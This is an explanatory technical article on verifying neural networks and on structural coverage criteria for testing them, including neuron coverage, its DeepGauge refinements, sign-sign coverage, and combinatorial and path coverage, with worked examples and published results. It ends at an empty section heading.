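# Neuron coverage and structural test criteria when a neural network cannot be exhaustively verified

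## Why most networks are tested and not exhaustively checked

Most neural networks cannot feasibly be proved to behave correctly on every possible input, so testers want a way to measure their tests. One measure is neuron coverage, the share of the network's neurons (its small internal computing units) that at least one test has pushed above a chosen threshold. Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced it in *DeepXplore* (2017), borrowing the idea from ordinary software testing, where engineers record how much of a program their tests have run. Other researchers have since proposed finer versions, and several groups have questioned whether higher coverage means that the tests find more mistakes.

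### What a network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier takes the brightness of each pixel and produces a score for each category, and the category with the highest score is its answer. Between the input and the output are layers of neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies every number from the preceding layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights and biases automatically over many examples until the outputs are mostly right, so nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows.

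The simple function is very often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, *x*). If the sum is positive, the neuron is on and passes the sum along unchanged; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. For example, a network with one input *x*, two neurons that compute max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), and an output that adds the two computes the absolute value of *x*. Only one neuron is on for positive *x* and only the other for negative *x*, and on each side of zero the network's graph is a straight line. Large ReLU networks are also made of flat pieces that join wherever some neuron switches on or off, but they have an enormous number of them.

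Training constrains a network's outputs only near the training examples, and outputs elsewhere can be badly wrong. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network gets it wrong. Pei and colleagues produced one for a driving network built to Nvidia's DAVE-2 design. The network correctly output a left turn for one road image, but for a slightly darker copy it output a right turn, into the guardrail. An accuracy score from a fixed test set doesn't reveal this error unless the set contains that darker copy.

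### Every input, or every pattern

Verifying a network means proving mathematically that it satisfies a stated property for every input in a defined set. The property might be that the network's label for a given image stays the same when each pixel changes by at most one grey level. The proof does not cover inputs outside the set.

Running a network on every possible input is infeasible even for small images. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the usual format for handwritten digits, has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, which makes 256^784 possible images, or about 10^1888. A machine running 10^18 images a second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than 10^36. Nearly all possible images are noise, but the check can't be limited to the ones that look like digits, because nobody has a definition of "looks like a digit" that a computer could enumerate, and an exact one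 would make the network unnecessary. Even the slight variations of a single image are too many to run one by one. If each pixel may go up or down by one grey level or stay the same, one digit has about 10^374 variants, while the standard test set for this task has 10,000 images.

Checking every on/off pattern of the ReLUs, rather than every input, could prove a property for infinitely many inputs, but there can be too many patterns to check. Once the on/off state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can determine whether any input with that pattern breaks the property. However, *n* ReLUs allow up to 2^*n* patterns, so 300 of them allow up to about 2 × 10^90.

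In the best-known early attempt at exhaustive checking, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined 45 networks of 300 hidden neurons each. The networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each takes five numbers, such as the distance and heading of an intruding aircraft, and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Engineers wanted the networks because they fit in under 3 megabytes, while the lookup table they would replace takes more than 2 gigabytes. An earlier certification effort for collision avoidance had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered that insufficient for a network, because its inputs vary continuously and a fault can lie between any two simulated points.

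The figure of 2^300 is an upper limit, because some patterns may be impossible. The two-neuron network above has four conceivable patterns, but no input turns both neurons on. Reluplex, the group's algorithm, uses such restrictions to check fewer cases. It keeps upper and lower bounds on every neuron's sum, and when the bounds show that a neuron can only be on, or only off, it skips the other case. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only for neurons whose input and output repeatedly fail to match the ReLU function during the search. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds fixed the rest as on or off. For 42 of the networks, they proved that the output is never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, within the property's limits. They also found an input on which one network disagreed with the lookup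 table. Checking a single property on 41 networks took 394,517 seconds, about four and a half days, and the solver ran out of time on four more.

### Why no general shortcut is likely

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a given ReLU network has an input that satisfies one set of linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies another. A verifier uses the output constraints to describe a violation of the property, so the property holds if no such input exists. Proposed solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, and a fast general method for solving one such problem would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

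Checking whether a proposed input meets a requirement takes one run of the network. Deciding whether any such input exists appears much harder in general. Katz and colleagues showed that a ReLU network can encode any instance of 3-SAT, a classic hard problem. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and solving it means deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − (*a* + *b* + *c*)) equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is, and it needs a single ReLU. "Not *c*" is just 1 − *c*. The network adds the results for all *n* clauses, and any input that makes the total equal *n* is a solution. A few extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT instance quickly, and no known method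 does that.

The result concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify, and some large ones are. But unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution, no verifier can have a running time that grows only moderately with network size for all networks. Testing can prove that a property fails by finding one input that violates it, but no number of passing inputs proves that the property holds.

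### What verifiers can prove now

Research groups compare their verifiers in a yearly competition on shared problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Like Reluplex it computes guaranteed bounds for the neurons and splits into cases where the bounds are too loose, but it does so in bulk on graphics processors. All 186 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of about two minutes each, are now routine for three different tools. Size alone does not decide the outcome, as a few of the benchmarks show (parameters are the weights and biases together):

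| Networks | Parameters | Numbers in one input | Queries the winner settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Residual image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The VGG16 result is more limited than it looks, because some of its queries let only a single pixel vary. The winner had more trouble with the transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, even though they are about two thousand times smaller than VGG16 and each query allowed a change of only one grey level per pixel. Their proposers had removed the easiest queries beforehand, so 123 of 200 understates the share of ordinary images that the tool could handle. Verifiers also make mistakes. The fourth-placed tool returned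 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

For a tester, the bigger problem is that one proof covers very few inputs. A typical robustness query concerns one test image and its close surroundings. Nobody can write "all photographs of stop signs" as a set of constraints, so a verifier cannot check a network on all of them. Verification covers even less for language models. *DeepXplore*-era tools did not attempt them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checked next-token predictions on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, and certified about 40% of 50 samples against a perturbation of 0.002. Those certificates are not strict proofs, because they depend on a safety factor that the researchers raised until the unsound cases disappeared.

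### How ordinary software handles the same problem

Programmers faced this problem long before neural networks. A function of two 32-bit integers already has 2^64 possible inputs, about 18 billion billion. Programmers usually write a manageable number of tests and then measure which parts of the program those tests ran. Line coverage is the share of lines that at least one test executed, and branch coverage measures whether the tests made every "if" go both ways. Pei and colleagues illustrate why this helps with a program that fails only when its input is one particular hexadecimal value. A random test would have about one chance in four billion of hitting a given 32-bit value, but a coverage report shows that no test has entered that branch. Even so, a line that the tests have run may still be wrong.

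Aviation asks for more. DO-178C, the standard that American and European authorities accept for airborne software, requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for code whose failure could be catastrophic. Under MC/DC the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a warning should sound if the landing gear is up and either the altitude is low or the flaps are set for landing. Three conditions give eight combinations, and four tests are enough for MC/DC:

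| Gear up | Altitude low | Flaps set for landing | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |

The top two rows alone would satisfy branch coverage, since the warning sounds in one and stays silent in the other. But a program that ignored the flaps would also pass both tests. The bottom row catches that mistake. Flight software contains many long decisions of this sort, and MC/DC keeps the number of tests manageable. A decision with 20 independent conditions needs as few as 21 tests, while testing all combinations would take more than a million. DO-178C requires engineers to derive their tests from the requirements first and then use coverage to find what those tests missed. Code that the tests never run is a sign that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there.

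### Ten inputs and full code coverage

Code coverage does not carry over directly to a neural network, because the program that runs the network contains almost no decisions. It goes through the layers in order, multiplies, adds and applies the ReLU, and it executes the same lines for an image of a stop sign, a cat or random noise. For a given architecture, the network's quality depends on its weights, which are data rather than code. Replacing them all with random numbers would not change line coverage.

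Pei and colleagues compared line coverage of the Python code with neuron coverage in fifteen networks, three for each of five tasks: classifying handwritten digits, classifying ImageNet photographs, steering from road video, detecting malicious PDF files, and detecting malicious Android apps. They ran each network on ten randomly picked test inputs. Line coverage was 100% for all fifteen networks, and for most of them a single input was enough. They counted a neuron as covered if its output, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within its layer where necessary, exceeded 0.75 for at least one of the ten inputs. Neuron coverage ranged from 0.3%, for the photograph classifier ResNet50, to 33.1%, for a digit network with 148 neurons.

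Pei and colleagues concluded that neuron coverage measures the thoroughness of a set of tests significantly better than code coverage does. The case against code coverage is hard to dispute, since a measure that is full after ten inputs cannot distinguish a careful test suite from a careless one. The evidence for neuron coverage is much weaker. Its low percentages, which are partly due to a threshold as high as 0.75, show that it has room to rise, but not that it is related to mistakes. Pei and colleagues also found that, in a digit network with 268 neurons, two images of the same digit shared 74.2 activated neurons on average, out of about 84 per image, while images of different digits shared 45.9. Activated neurons therefore reflect something about the content of the input, but the experiment did not test whether they reflect anything about faults.

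Neuron coverage was still attractive because it gave testers a manageable target. ResNet50 takes 150,528 numbers as input, which allows roughly 10^362,507 different images, far too many to test. Pei and colleagues count 94,059 neurons in it, so a tester can note which ones no test has activated yet and look for inputs that activate them.

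## Measuring neuron and boundary coverage

A coverage criterion defines targets inside a network and gives the share of them that the test suite, the set of inputs used for testing, has hit. Neuron coverage has one target per neuron, which is hit when a test activates that neuron, so the tester must decide what counts as activated. Later criteria set several targets per neuron, or look at which neurons in a layer are the most active. The share is simple to calculate for every criterion, but choices that look like details can move it from one end of the scale to the other.

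Two tests on a layer of three neurons are enough to show how the criteria work. A neuron's training range is the interval between its lowest and highest activations on the training data.

| Neuron | Training range | Activation on test A | Activation on test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0 to 4 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

### A single threshold

Let *N* be the set of neurons, *T* the test suite and φ(*x*, *n*) the activation of neuron *n* on test *x*. Vertical bars mean "the number of". For neuron coverage (NC), the tester picks a threshold *t* and counts the neurons that exceed it at least once:

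NC = |{*n* in *N* : φ(*x*, *n*) > *t* for at least one *x* in *T*}| / |*N*|

At a threshold of 0.5, test A covers neuron 1, test B covers neuron 2, and both tests cover neuron 3, so NC is 100%. At a threshold of 1, neither test covers neuron 1, so NC falls to 2/3, or 67%.

The formula in *DeepXplore*, by Pei and colleagues, has the symbol ∀ ("for all") where the one above has "for at least one". Taken literally, it would count only neurons that exceed the threshold on every test, so adding a test could never raise coverage. In the example, only neuron 3 exceeds 0.5 on every test, so coverage would be 33%. Pei and colleagues evidently did not compute it that way. In their comparison with code coverage, a neuron counted as covered if one input pushed it above the threshold, and their results fit only that reading. In the three digit networks, coverage rose from at most 33.1% on ten images to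 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on the full test set of 10,000.

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) repeats the mistake by reprinting the formula with the ∀. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) defines NC in words, using "at least one", which is the correct definition to implement in code.

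### Slices of the training range

Neuron coverage counts an activation just above the threshold the same as one ten times higher. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed five criteria that make finer distinctions. Three of them use each neuron's training range. The tester runs the whole training set (60,000 images for the digit networks) through the finished network and records each neuron's lowest and highest activations, low(*n*) and high(*n*). Ma and colleagues reason that training data shapes a network roughly as a programmer shapes ordinary software, so activations inside the range reflect the network's main behaviour and those outside it are corner cases. A full statistical profile of each neuron would describe the main behaviour better, but they judged that it would take too much computation for networks of practical size.

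*k*-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) cuts each neuron's training range into *k* equal slices and counts how many of them the tests have reached:

KMNC = (slices that at least one test reaches, added up over all neurons) / (*k* × |*N*|)

With *k* = 4, the three neurons in the example have 12 slices in total. Neuron 1's slices are 0.25 wide, so its activations of 0.6 and 0.1 fall in the third and first slices. Neuron 2's slices are 0.5 wide, so 0.3 and 1.8 fall in the first and fourth. Neuron 3's slices are 1 wide, so 1.5 falls in the second, while 4.5 is outside the training range and is not counted. The tests cover 5 of the 12 slices, or 42%.

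### Outside the training range

Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) pick up the activations that KMNC ignores. Let Upper be the set of neurons that exceed high(*n*) on at least one test, and Lower the set that fall below low(*n*) on at least one test. Then:

NBC = (|Upper| + |Lower|) / (2 × |*N*|)

SNAC = |Upper| / |*N*|

In the example, the only activation outside its neuron's range is neuron 3's 4.5 on test A, which is above the range. Each of the three neurons has one region above its range and one below, so the tests cover one of six regions and NBC is 1/6, or 17%. SNAC counts only the three upper regions, so it is 1/3. Ma and colleagues defined a separate criterion for the upper regions because some interpretability research had suggested that unusually active neurons carry useful patterns.

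Both figures are zero for the training set, because the training inputs set the limits. A score above zero means that at least one test input pushed a neuron's output outside its training range. This happens often in a large network. When Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 ordinary ImageNet test photographs through ResNet50, 4.7% of its neurons, about 4,400, exceeded their training maximum at least once.

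The highest achievable NBC can also be well below 100%. If the three neurons in the example are ReLUs, their outputs cannot fall below 0, which is already the bottom of their training ranges. No test can then reach the three lower regions, so NBC cannot exceed 50%. Ma and colleagues suspect that ReLUs explain why NBC was lower than SNAC in four of their five networks.

### The most active neurons in each layer

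Ma and colleagues' two remaining criteria use neither a threshold nor the training range. They rank the neurons within each layer, separately for every test. Top-*k* neuron coverage (TKNC) is the share of neurons that have ranked among the *k* most active in their layer at least once:

TKNC = |{*n* in *N* : *n* is in the top *k* of its layer for at least one *x* in *T*}| / |*N*|

With *k* = 1, neuron 3 has the highest activation on test A and neuron 2 on test B, so TKNC is 67%. With *k* = 2, test A also covers neuron 1, so TKNC rises to 100%.

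Top-*k* neuron patterns (TKNP) is the number of different patterns that a test suite produces, reported as a count rather than a percentage. A test's pattern lists the top-*k* neurons in every layer. The two tests produce two patterns at *k* = 1, {3} and {2}, and two at *k* = 2, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. At *k* = 3, every test produces the same pattern because the layer has only three neurons, so TKNP falls to 1. In a network with many layers, two tests share a pattern only if their top neurons match in every layer. Of the six criteria, only TKNP records which neurons are active together, an idea that later criteria for groups of neurons take much further.

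### Scaling

Activations may reach the hundreds in one layer and stay below 1 in another, so the same raw threshold is much harder to exceed in some layers than in others. Pei and colleagues therefore rescaled each layer's activations to between 0 and 1. For each input separately, they subtracted the layer's lowest activation and divided by the difference between its highest and lowest.

On test A the lowest activation is 0.3 and the highest is 4.5, so the three neurons' scaled activations are 0.07, 0 and 1. On test B they are 0, 1 and 0.82. Neuron 1 no longer exceeds the threshold of 0.5 on either test, so NC drops from 100% to 67% for the same network, tests and threshold.

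After scaling, neuron 1 no longer counts as covered because neuron 3 output 4.5 on test A. If neuron 3 had output 0.8, neuron 1's 0.6 would have scaled to 0.6 and counted as covered. Scaling also hides the layer's overall activation strength, because halving every activation leaves the scaled values unchanged. Unless all activations in a layer are equal, the most active neuron scales to exactly 1, so any single test covers at least one neuron in that layer at every threshold below 1.

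Ma and colleagues object that a scaled value of 0.3 means something different for each input. They instead fix the limits once for each neuron, using the training data. Dividing each activation in the example by the neuron's training maximum gives highest values of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.13, and NC at a threshold of 0.5 returns to 100%. This makes the scale consistent across inputs, but it requires a pass over the training set, which an outside tester may not have.

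### The threshold

Ma and colleagues also criticise the use of one threshold for all neurons. Neuron 1 never exceeded 1 in training, so covering it at a threshold of 1 requires a higher output than any it produced in training, while the same threshold is only a quarter of the way up neuron 3's range. Some real neurons vary so little that they can never exceed even a modest threshold.

Harel-Canada and colleagues measured how much the threshold matters, using layer scaling and suites of 100 images. The table shows three of their eight networks and the average of all eight.

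| Network | Threshold 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier (FCNet5) | 96.09% | 61.21% | 15.01% | 4.33% |
| Driving network (DAVE-2) | 78.11% | 13.32% | 2.45% | 0.72% |
| Photo classifier (DenseNet121) | 96.46% | 12.88% | 1.20% | 0.16% |
| Average of eight networks | 85.61% | 22.79% | 4.78% | 1.20% |

Raising the threshold lowers the coverage figures and can also change which network has the highest coverage. The photo classifier has the highest coverage of the three networks at a threshold of 0 and the lowest at every other setting. Pei and colleagues used three thresholds in one paper: 0.75 to compare NC with code coverage, 0.25 to study how varied their generated tests were, and 0 for most of their test generation.

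### The number of slices and the edges of the range

In KMNC, *k* plays the role of the threshold. The example's two tests score 83% with *k* = 2 (5 of 6 slices), 42% with *k* = 4 and 1.7% with *k* = 100 (5 of 300). Each test covers at most one slice per neuron, so a suite's score cannot exceed the number of tests divided by *k*, which is 50% for two tests with *k* = 4.

That ceiling complicates comparisons within Ma and colleagues' results, because they used 10,000 test images for the digit networks but only 5,000 for the ImageNet ones. At *k* = 10,000, the digit network LeNet-4 scored 39.7% out of a possible 100%, and ResNet50 scored 22.8% out of a possible 50%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the size and complexity of the ImageNet networks may explain their lower coverage, though they note that ResNet50 scored higher than the smaller VGG-19. The smaller test suite is also part of the explanation.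 At *k* = 1,000, both suites were large enough to reach 100% and LeNet-4 still scored higher, 70.4% against 43.0%, but it also had twice as many tests to fill its slices.

A large *k* also takes more memory. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Antidote or Placebo?* that KMNC must store *k* + 2 values per neuron, while NC needs only one. For ResNet50 with *k* = 10,000, that is about 941 million values. Ma and colleagues chose their two settings of *k* with the size of the test set in mind and left the search for better ones to future work.

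The edges of the training range are also a choice. A neuron's maximum depends on a single training input, so adding one unusual image can change it. If a training image had raised neuron 3's activation to 5, its range would run from 0 to 5 and test A's 4.5 would lie inside it. SNAC and NBC would both fall to zero, and KMNC would rise from 42% to 50%, with no change to the network or the tests. Testers can also widen the range on purpose, to count only activations well outside the training range. Ma and colleagues widened it at both ends by half a standard deviation of the neuron's training activations, and then by a whole one. In LeNet-4, which has 148 neurons by their count, SNAC fell from 13.5% to 1.4% and then 0.7%, or from 20 neurons to two and then one.

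### What counts as a neuron

All six criteria require the tester to count neurons, and in image networks there is more than one way to do so. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes one number at each position. The grid of results from one filter is a channel. According to Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, most of the papers it discusses call the whole channel a neuron, while some researchers use the word only for a single position within it.

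The two conventions give very different totals for Nvidia's DAVE-2 driving network. Pei and colleagues count 1,560 neurons, and Harel-Canada and colleagues count 82,669. The network has five convolutional layers with 24, 36, 48, 64 and 64 filters, then layers of 1,164, 100, 50 and 10 ordinary neurons, and one output. Counting each channel as a neuron gives 236, and the 1,324 ordinary neurons bring the total to 1,560. Counting each position in each channel as a neuron, with the road images shrunk to 100 by 100 pixels, gives 81,344, and the ordinary neurons and the output bring the total to 82,669.

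Percentages based on these totals describe different parts of the network. Pei and colleagues' count places 85% of the neurons in the ordinary layers near the output, while Harel-Canada and colleagues' count places more than 98% in the convolutional layers, which mostly process the image. A test suite could therefore score well by one count and badly by the other.

When each channel counts as one neuron, the tester must also reduce the channel's many activations to one number. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.fuzz_testing.model_coverage_metrics*, part of a testing library, averages each channel over its positions before applying the threshold. Ren and colleagues describe such pooling as common in tests of image networks. Suppose a filter responds to a small detail with an activation of 6 at one position and 0 at the other 2,303. The average is 0.003, so at a threshold of 0.5 the channel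 is uncovered. Taking the maximum would make it covered, and counting positions separately would give one covered neuron and 2,303 uncovered ones. Averaging is a poor choice for a tester who cares about small objects, such as a distant pedestrian, because it nearly erases a strong local response.

The count also depends on which layers the tester includes. Pei and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both list 16,168 neurons for the photo classifier VGG-19, made up of 5,504 channels in the convolutional layers, 9,192 neurons in the fully connected layers and 1,472 channels in the pooling layers. Pooling layers have no weights. They shrink each channel by keeping the largest of every few neighbouring values, so about 9% of the "neurons" in VGG-19 are reduced copies of others. When Pei and colleagues timed how quickly *DeepXplore* could reach 100% neuron coverage, they excluded the fully connected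 layers because some neurons there were very hard to activate. Testers of language models face further decisions about what counts as a neuron.

### Signs of a badly chosen setting

A setting is useless for comparing test suites if every suite gets nearly the same figure, as can happen near 100%. DeepGauge's companion website reports almost 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 for the networks that Ma and colleagues studied, whichever suite they ran. Ren and colleagues also found saturation in the transformer language model BERT, which had reached 100% at a threshold of 0.25 before they added any adversarial examples. Dong and colleagues repeat an earlier finding that a few samples easily reach high neuron coverage, but Pei and colleagues' ten images did not do so at the strict threshold the researchers set.

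TKNP is a count with no 100% mark, so it saturates when almost every input produces its own pattern. This happened on both ImageNet networks, where 5,000 test images produced 4,999 patterns at each of *k* = 1, 2 and 3, so TKNP did little more than count the images. In LeNet-1, the smallest digit network, TKNP still distinguished between test suites because 10,000 images produced only 76 patterns at *k* = 1 and 3,716 at *k* = 3.

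Coverage can also stay near zero as tests are added. With the range widened by a full standard deviation, LeNet-4's SNAC was 0.7%, or one neuron out of 148. When Ma and colleagues doubled the test suite by adding 10,000 adversarial examples, SNAC stayed at 0.7% for three of the four methods of generating them and rose to 2.0% for the fourth. Counts this low cannot be used to rank test suites, because a difference of one neuron can change the order.

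A quick way to catch both problems is to compute coverage for growing parts of the same suite, say 10, 100 and 1,000 tests, before comparing anything. At a usable setting, coverage rises as tests are added and is still below 100% at the end. If it stops rising early, well short of 100%, the remaining targets may be impossible to hit, like the lower regions of ReLU neurons, in which case more tests will not help.

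### What to report with the figure

Papers use the same criterion name for different formulas. *DeepGauge* gives partial credit for each slice of a neuron's range that the tests hit, but *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) counts a neuron as multisection-covered only if the tests hit every slice. None of the three neurons in the example qualifies, so the 42% becomes 0%. The survey and *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also define neuron boundary coverage by the upper limit alone, the latter explicitly for simplicity. This changes the example's 1/6 to 1/3, which *DeepGauge* would call SNAC.

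Two coverage figures are therefore comparable only if they come with the following details, and the details match:

- the formula, including whether partly covered neurons earn partial credit
- the layers included, and whether a neuron is a channel or a position
- how the tester reduced a channel to one number, if channels are the neurons
- whether the activations are raw or scaled, and if scaled, by layer and input or by training range
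- the threshold or *k*, and for KMNC, NBC and SNAC the data that set the range and any widening of it
- the number of tests and where they came from

Storing each neuron's highest and lowest raw activation over the whole suite lets testers recompute unscaled NC at any threshold, and NBC and SNAC for any training range, without running the network again. KMNC and the top-*k* criteria require the activations from every test.

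## Measuring how neurons act together

Neuron coverage (NC) records which neurons the tests have activated, but not which were active together. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and there are two test suites with two tests each. In the first suite, one test activates both neurons and the other activates neither. In the second, each test activates a different neuron. Both suites reach 100% NC, but if the network fails only when both neurons are active, only the first suite can reveal the failure.

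Coverage counts also don't measure how unusual each input is. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, point out that *k*-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) gives the same score to every input that keeps all neurons within their training ranges, however unusual the input is. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) records that a neuron left its range but not how far outside it went.

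Later criteria therefore use larger units, such as pairs of neurons, combinations, paths or whole layers. Most of them cost more to compute.

### One neuron's effect on the next

*Testing Deep Neural Networks*, by Youcheng Sun and colleagues, adapts MC/DC, the aviation software rule that tests must show each condition in a decision changing the outcome on its own. A neuron in one layer stands for the condition, and a neuron in the next layer stands for the decision. Sign-sign coverage (SS) aims to cover every such pair. Two tests cover a pair if, from one test to the other, the first neuron switches on or off, no other neuron in its layer switches, and the second neuron switches too.

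Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a small network. It has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and three neurons in its first hidden layer:

h1 = 4*a* + *b*, h2 = −2*b*, h3 = −*a* + *b*

A neuron in the next layer computes d = 2 × h1 − 7 × h2 + h3, with any negative h replaced by 0. A sum of exactly zero counts as on.

| Input (*a*, *b*) | h1 | h2 | h3 | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −0.1) | −0.1, off | 0.2, on | −0.1, off | −1.4, off |
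| (1, −0.1) | 3.9, on | 0.2, on | −1.1, off | 6.4, on |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4, on | 0, on | −0.1, off | 0.8, on |
| (0, −1) | −1, off | 2, on | −1, off | −14, off |

The top two inputs cover the pair (h1, d) as intended in MC/DC. h1 switches while h2 keeps the same value, and d switches as a result.

The bottom two inputs, Sun and colleagues' own example, cover the same pair, but h1 is not what switches d off. Switching h1 off only lowers d from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as on. The drop to −14 comes from h2, which has a weight of −7 and rises from 0 to 2. The criterion misses this because h2 counts as on for both inputs. Holding a true-or-false condition fixed in ordinary software leaves nothing to vary, but a neuron's activation can change a great deal while the neuron stays on. A covered pair is therefore weaker evidence of influence than a covered condition in flight software.

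Three companion criteria replace one or both switches with a large change in value. In value-sign coverage, for example, no neuron in the first layer switches, but a change in their activations still makes the second neuron switch. The tester has to decide what counts as large. Sun and colleagues required the second neuron's value to at least double in one criterion and to grow at least fivefold in another, and describe these choices as experimental.

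SS is stricter than NC. Covering a pair requires the second neuron to be on for one of the two tests, so a suite that covers every pair also activates every hidden neuron. SS also has far more targets. One of Sun and colleagues' ten digit classifiers has 260 hidden neurons, in layers of 78, 62, 73 and 47, and 12,793 pairs between neighbouring hidden layers. Finding tests for one pair meant solving a linear program, which took less than a second on a laptop. Trying each pair once would take between two and three hours for this small network. Keeping only the ten largest weights into each neuron gave similar results with fewer targets.

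The generated suites covered 86.7% to 100% of the pairs in the ten networks, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the test pairs contained an adversarial example. These percentages do not show how much the criterion itself contributed, because the solver also searched for the smallest possible change to each image.

### Combinations and paths

Combinatorial testing is an established method for software with many settings. Most faults involve only a few settings at once, so engineers test every combination of any two or three settings and skip the rest. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, applied this to the on/off states of neurons in a layer and built a tool called DeepCT. They give an example with four neurons and four tests:

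| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | off | off | off | off |
| Test 2 | off | on | off | on |
| Test 3 | on | off | on | off |
| Test 4 | on | on | on | on |

The fourth test alone brings NC to 100%. The four neurons form six pairs, and each pair has four possible joint states. Neurons 1 and 3 always agree, as do neurons 2 and 4, so the tests reach only two of the four states for each of those pairs. Sparse coverage is the share of pairs for which the tests reach all four states, here 4 of 6, or 67%. Dense coverage is the share of all joint states that the tests reach, here 20 of 24, or 83%. The missing states may be impossible to reach, since two neurons with nearly identical weights might never disagree, but this can't be determined from the coverage figures.

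Path coverage extends the idea across layers. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes DeepPath, a family of path criteria that treats the network as a graph of neurons joined by weighted connections. In the version that Ren and colleagues analyse, a path consists of one neuron from each of several consecutive layers, and the tests should cover every combination of on/off states along every path. The table shows how this changes the number of targets in the 260-neuron classifier.

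| Target | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| Neuron (NC) | 260 |
| Pair in neighbouring hidden layers (SS) | 12,793 |
| On/off state of two neurons in a layer | 34,412 |
| On/off state of three neurons in a layer | 1,538,456 |
| On/off state of a path through three hidden layers | 4,526,000 |
| On/off state of a path through four hidden layers | 265,477,056 |
| On/off pattern of all hidden neurons | up to 2^260, about 10^78 |

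The last row is the set of patterns that makes exhaustive checking infeasible. *testing DNN*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Liverpool, compares each pattern to one execution path through a program.

The number of neuron pairs grows with the square of the layer's size, and each neuron added to the combination multiplies the total. A layer of 4,096 neurons, the size of the largest fully connected layers in the photo classifier VGG-19, has about 34 million targets for pairs and 92 billion for triples. Ren and colleagues classify both combinatorial and path coverage as exponential and left them out of their experiments on language models. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, also describes DeepCT's overhead as high on large networks.

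*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) combines the two ideas by measuring coverage over triplets of two neurons in one layer and one in the next. Ten random inputs covered only 8.9% of its targets, so coverage at least doesn't saturate after a few inputs.

The evidence that combinatorial coverage finds mistakes is weaker than it looks. Ma, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified digits and tried 10,000 random changes to each. They excluded the 266 digits where a change had produced an adversarial example on either of two networks, then ran DeepCT on 50 of the rest. About 10% of DeepCT's tests were adversarial, while none of the random ones were. Random testing was almost certain to find none, because the researchers had removed every digit on which it had succeeded. The experiment shows that DeepCT can find mistakes that random changes miss, but it is not a fair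 comparison of the two methods.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, reduced the number of paths by keeping only those that matter for a decision. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score of the winning category and divides it backwards among the neurons of each layer. The neurons with the largest shares form the input's critical path. In a VGG16 classifier of small photographs, the critical path contained 17.9% of each layer's neurons on average. Setting those neurons to zero changed the predicted category of every training image, while doing the same to all the other neurons changed 0.1% of the predictions. The separation was less clear on larger photographs, where the path contained 65.9% of the neurons and setting the rest to zero still changed 13.2% of the predictions.

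Xie and colleagues then grouped the training images' paths into a few clusters per category. For each layer, they measured how much a test's path overlaps with each cluster's path. They divided the range of overlap into equal buckets, and each bucket is a target for testing. Ten categories, four clusters per category, five layers and 200 buckets give 40,000 targets, far fewer than the number of possible paths. The method requires access to the network's weights, works only for classifiers, and has three settings to tune besides the number of buckets.

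### Distance from the training data

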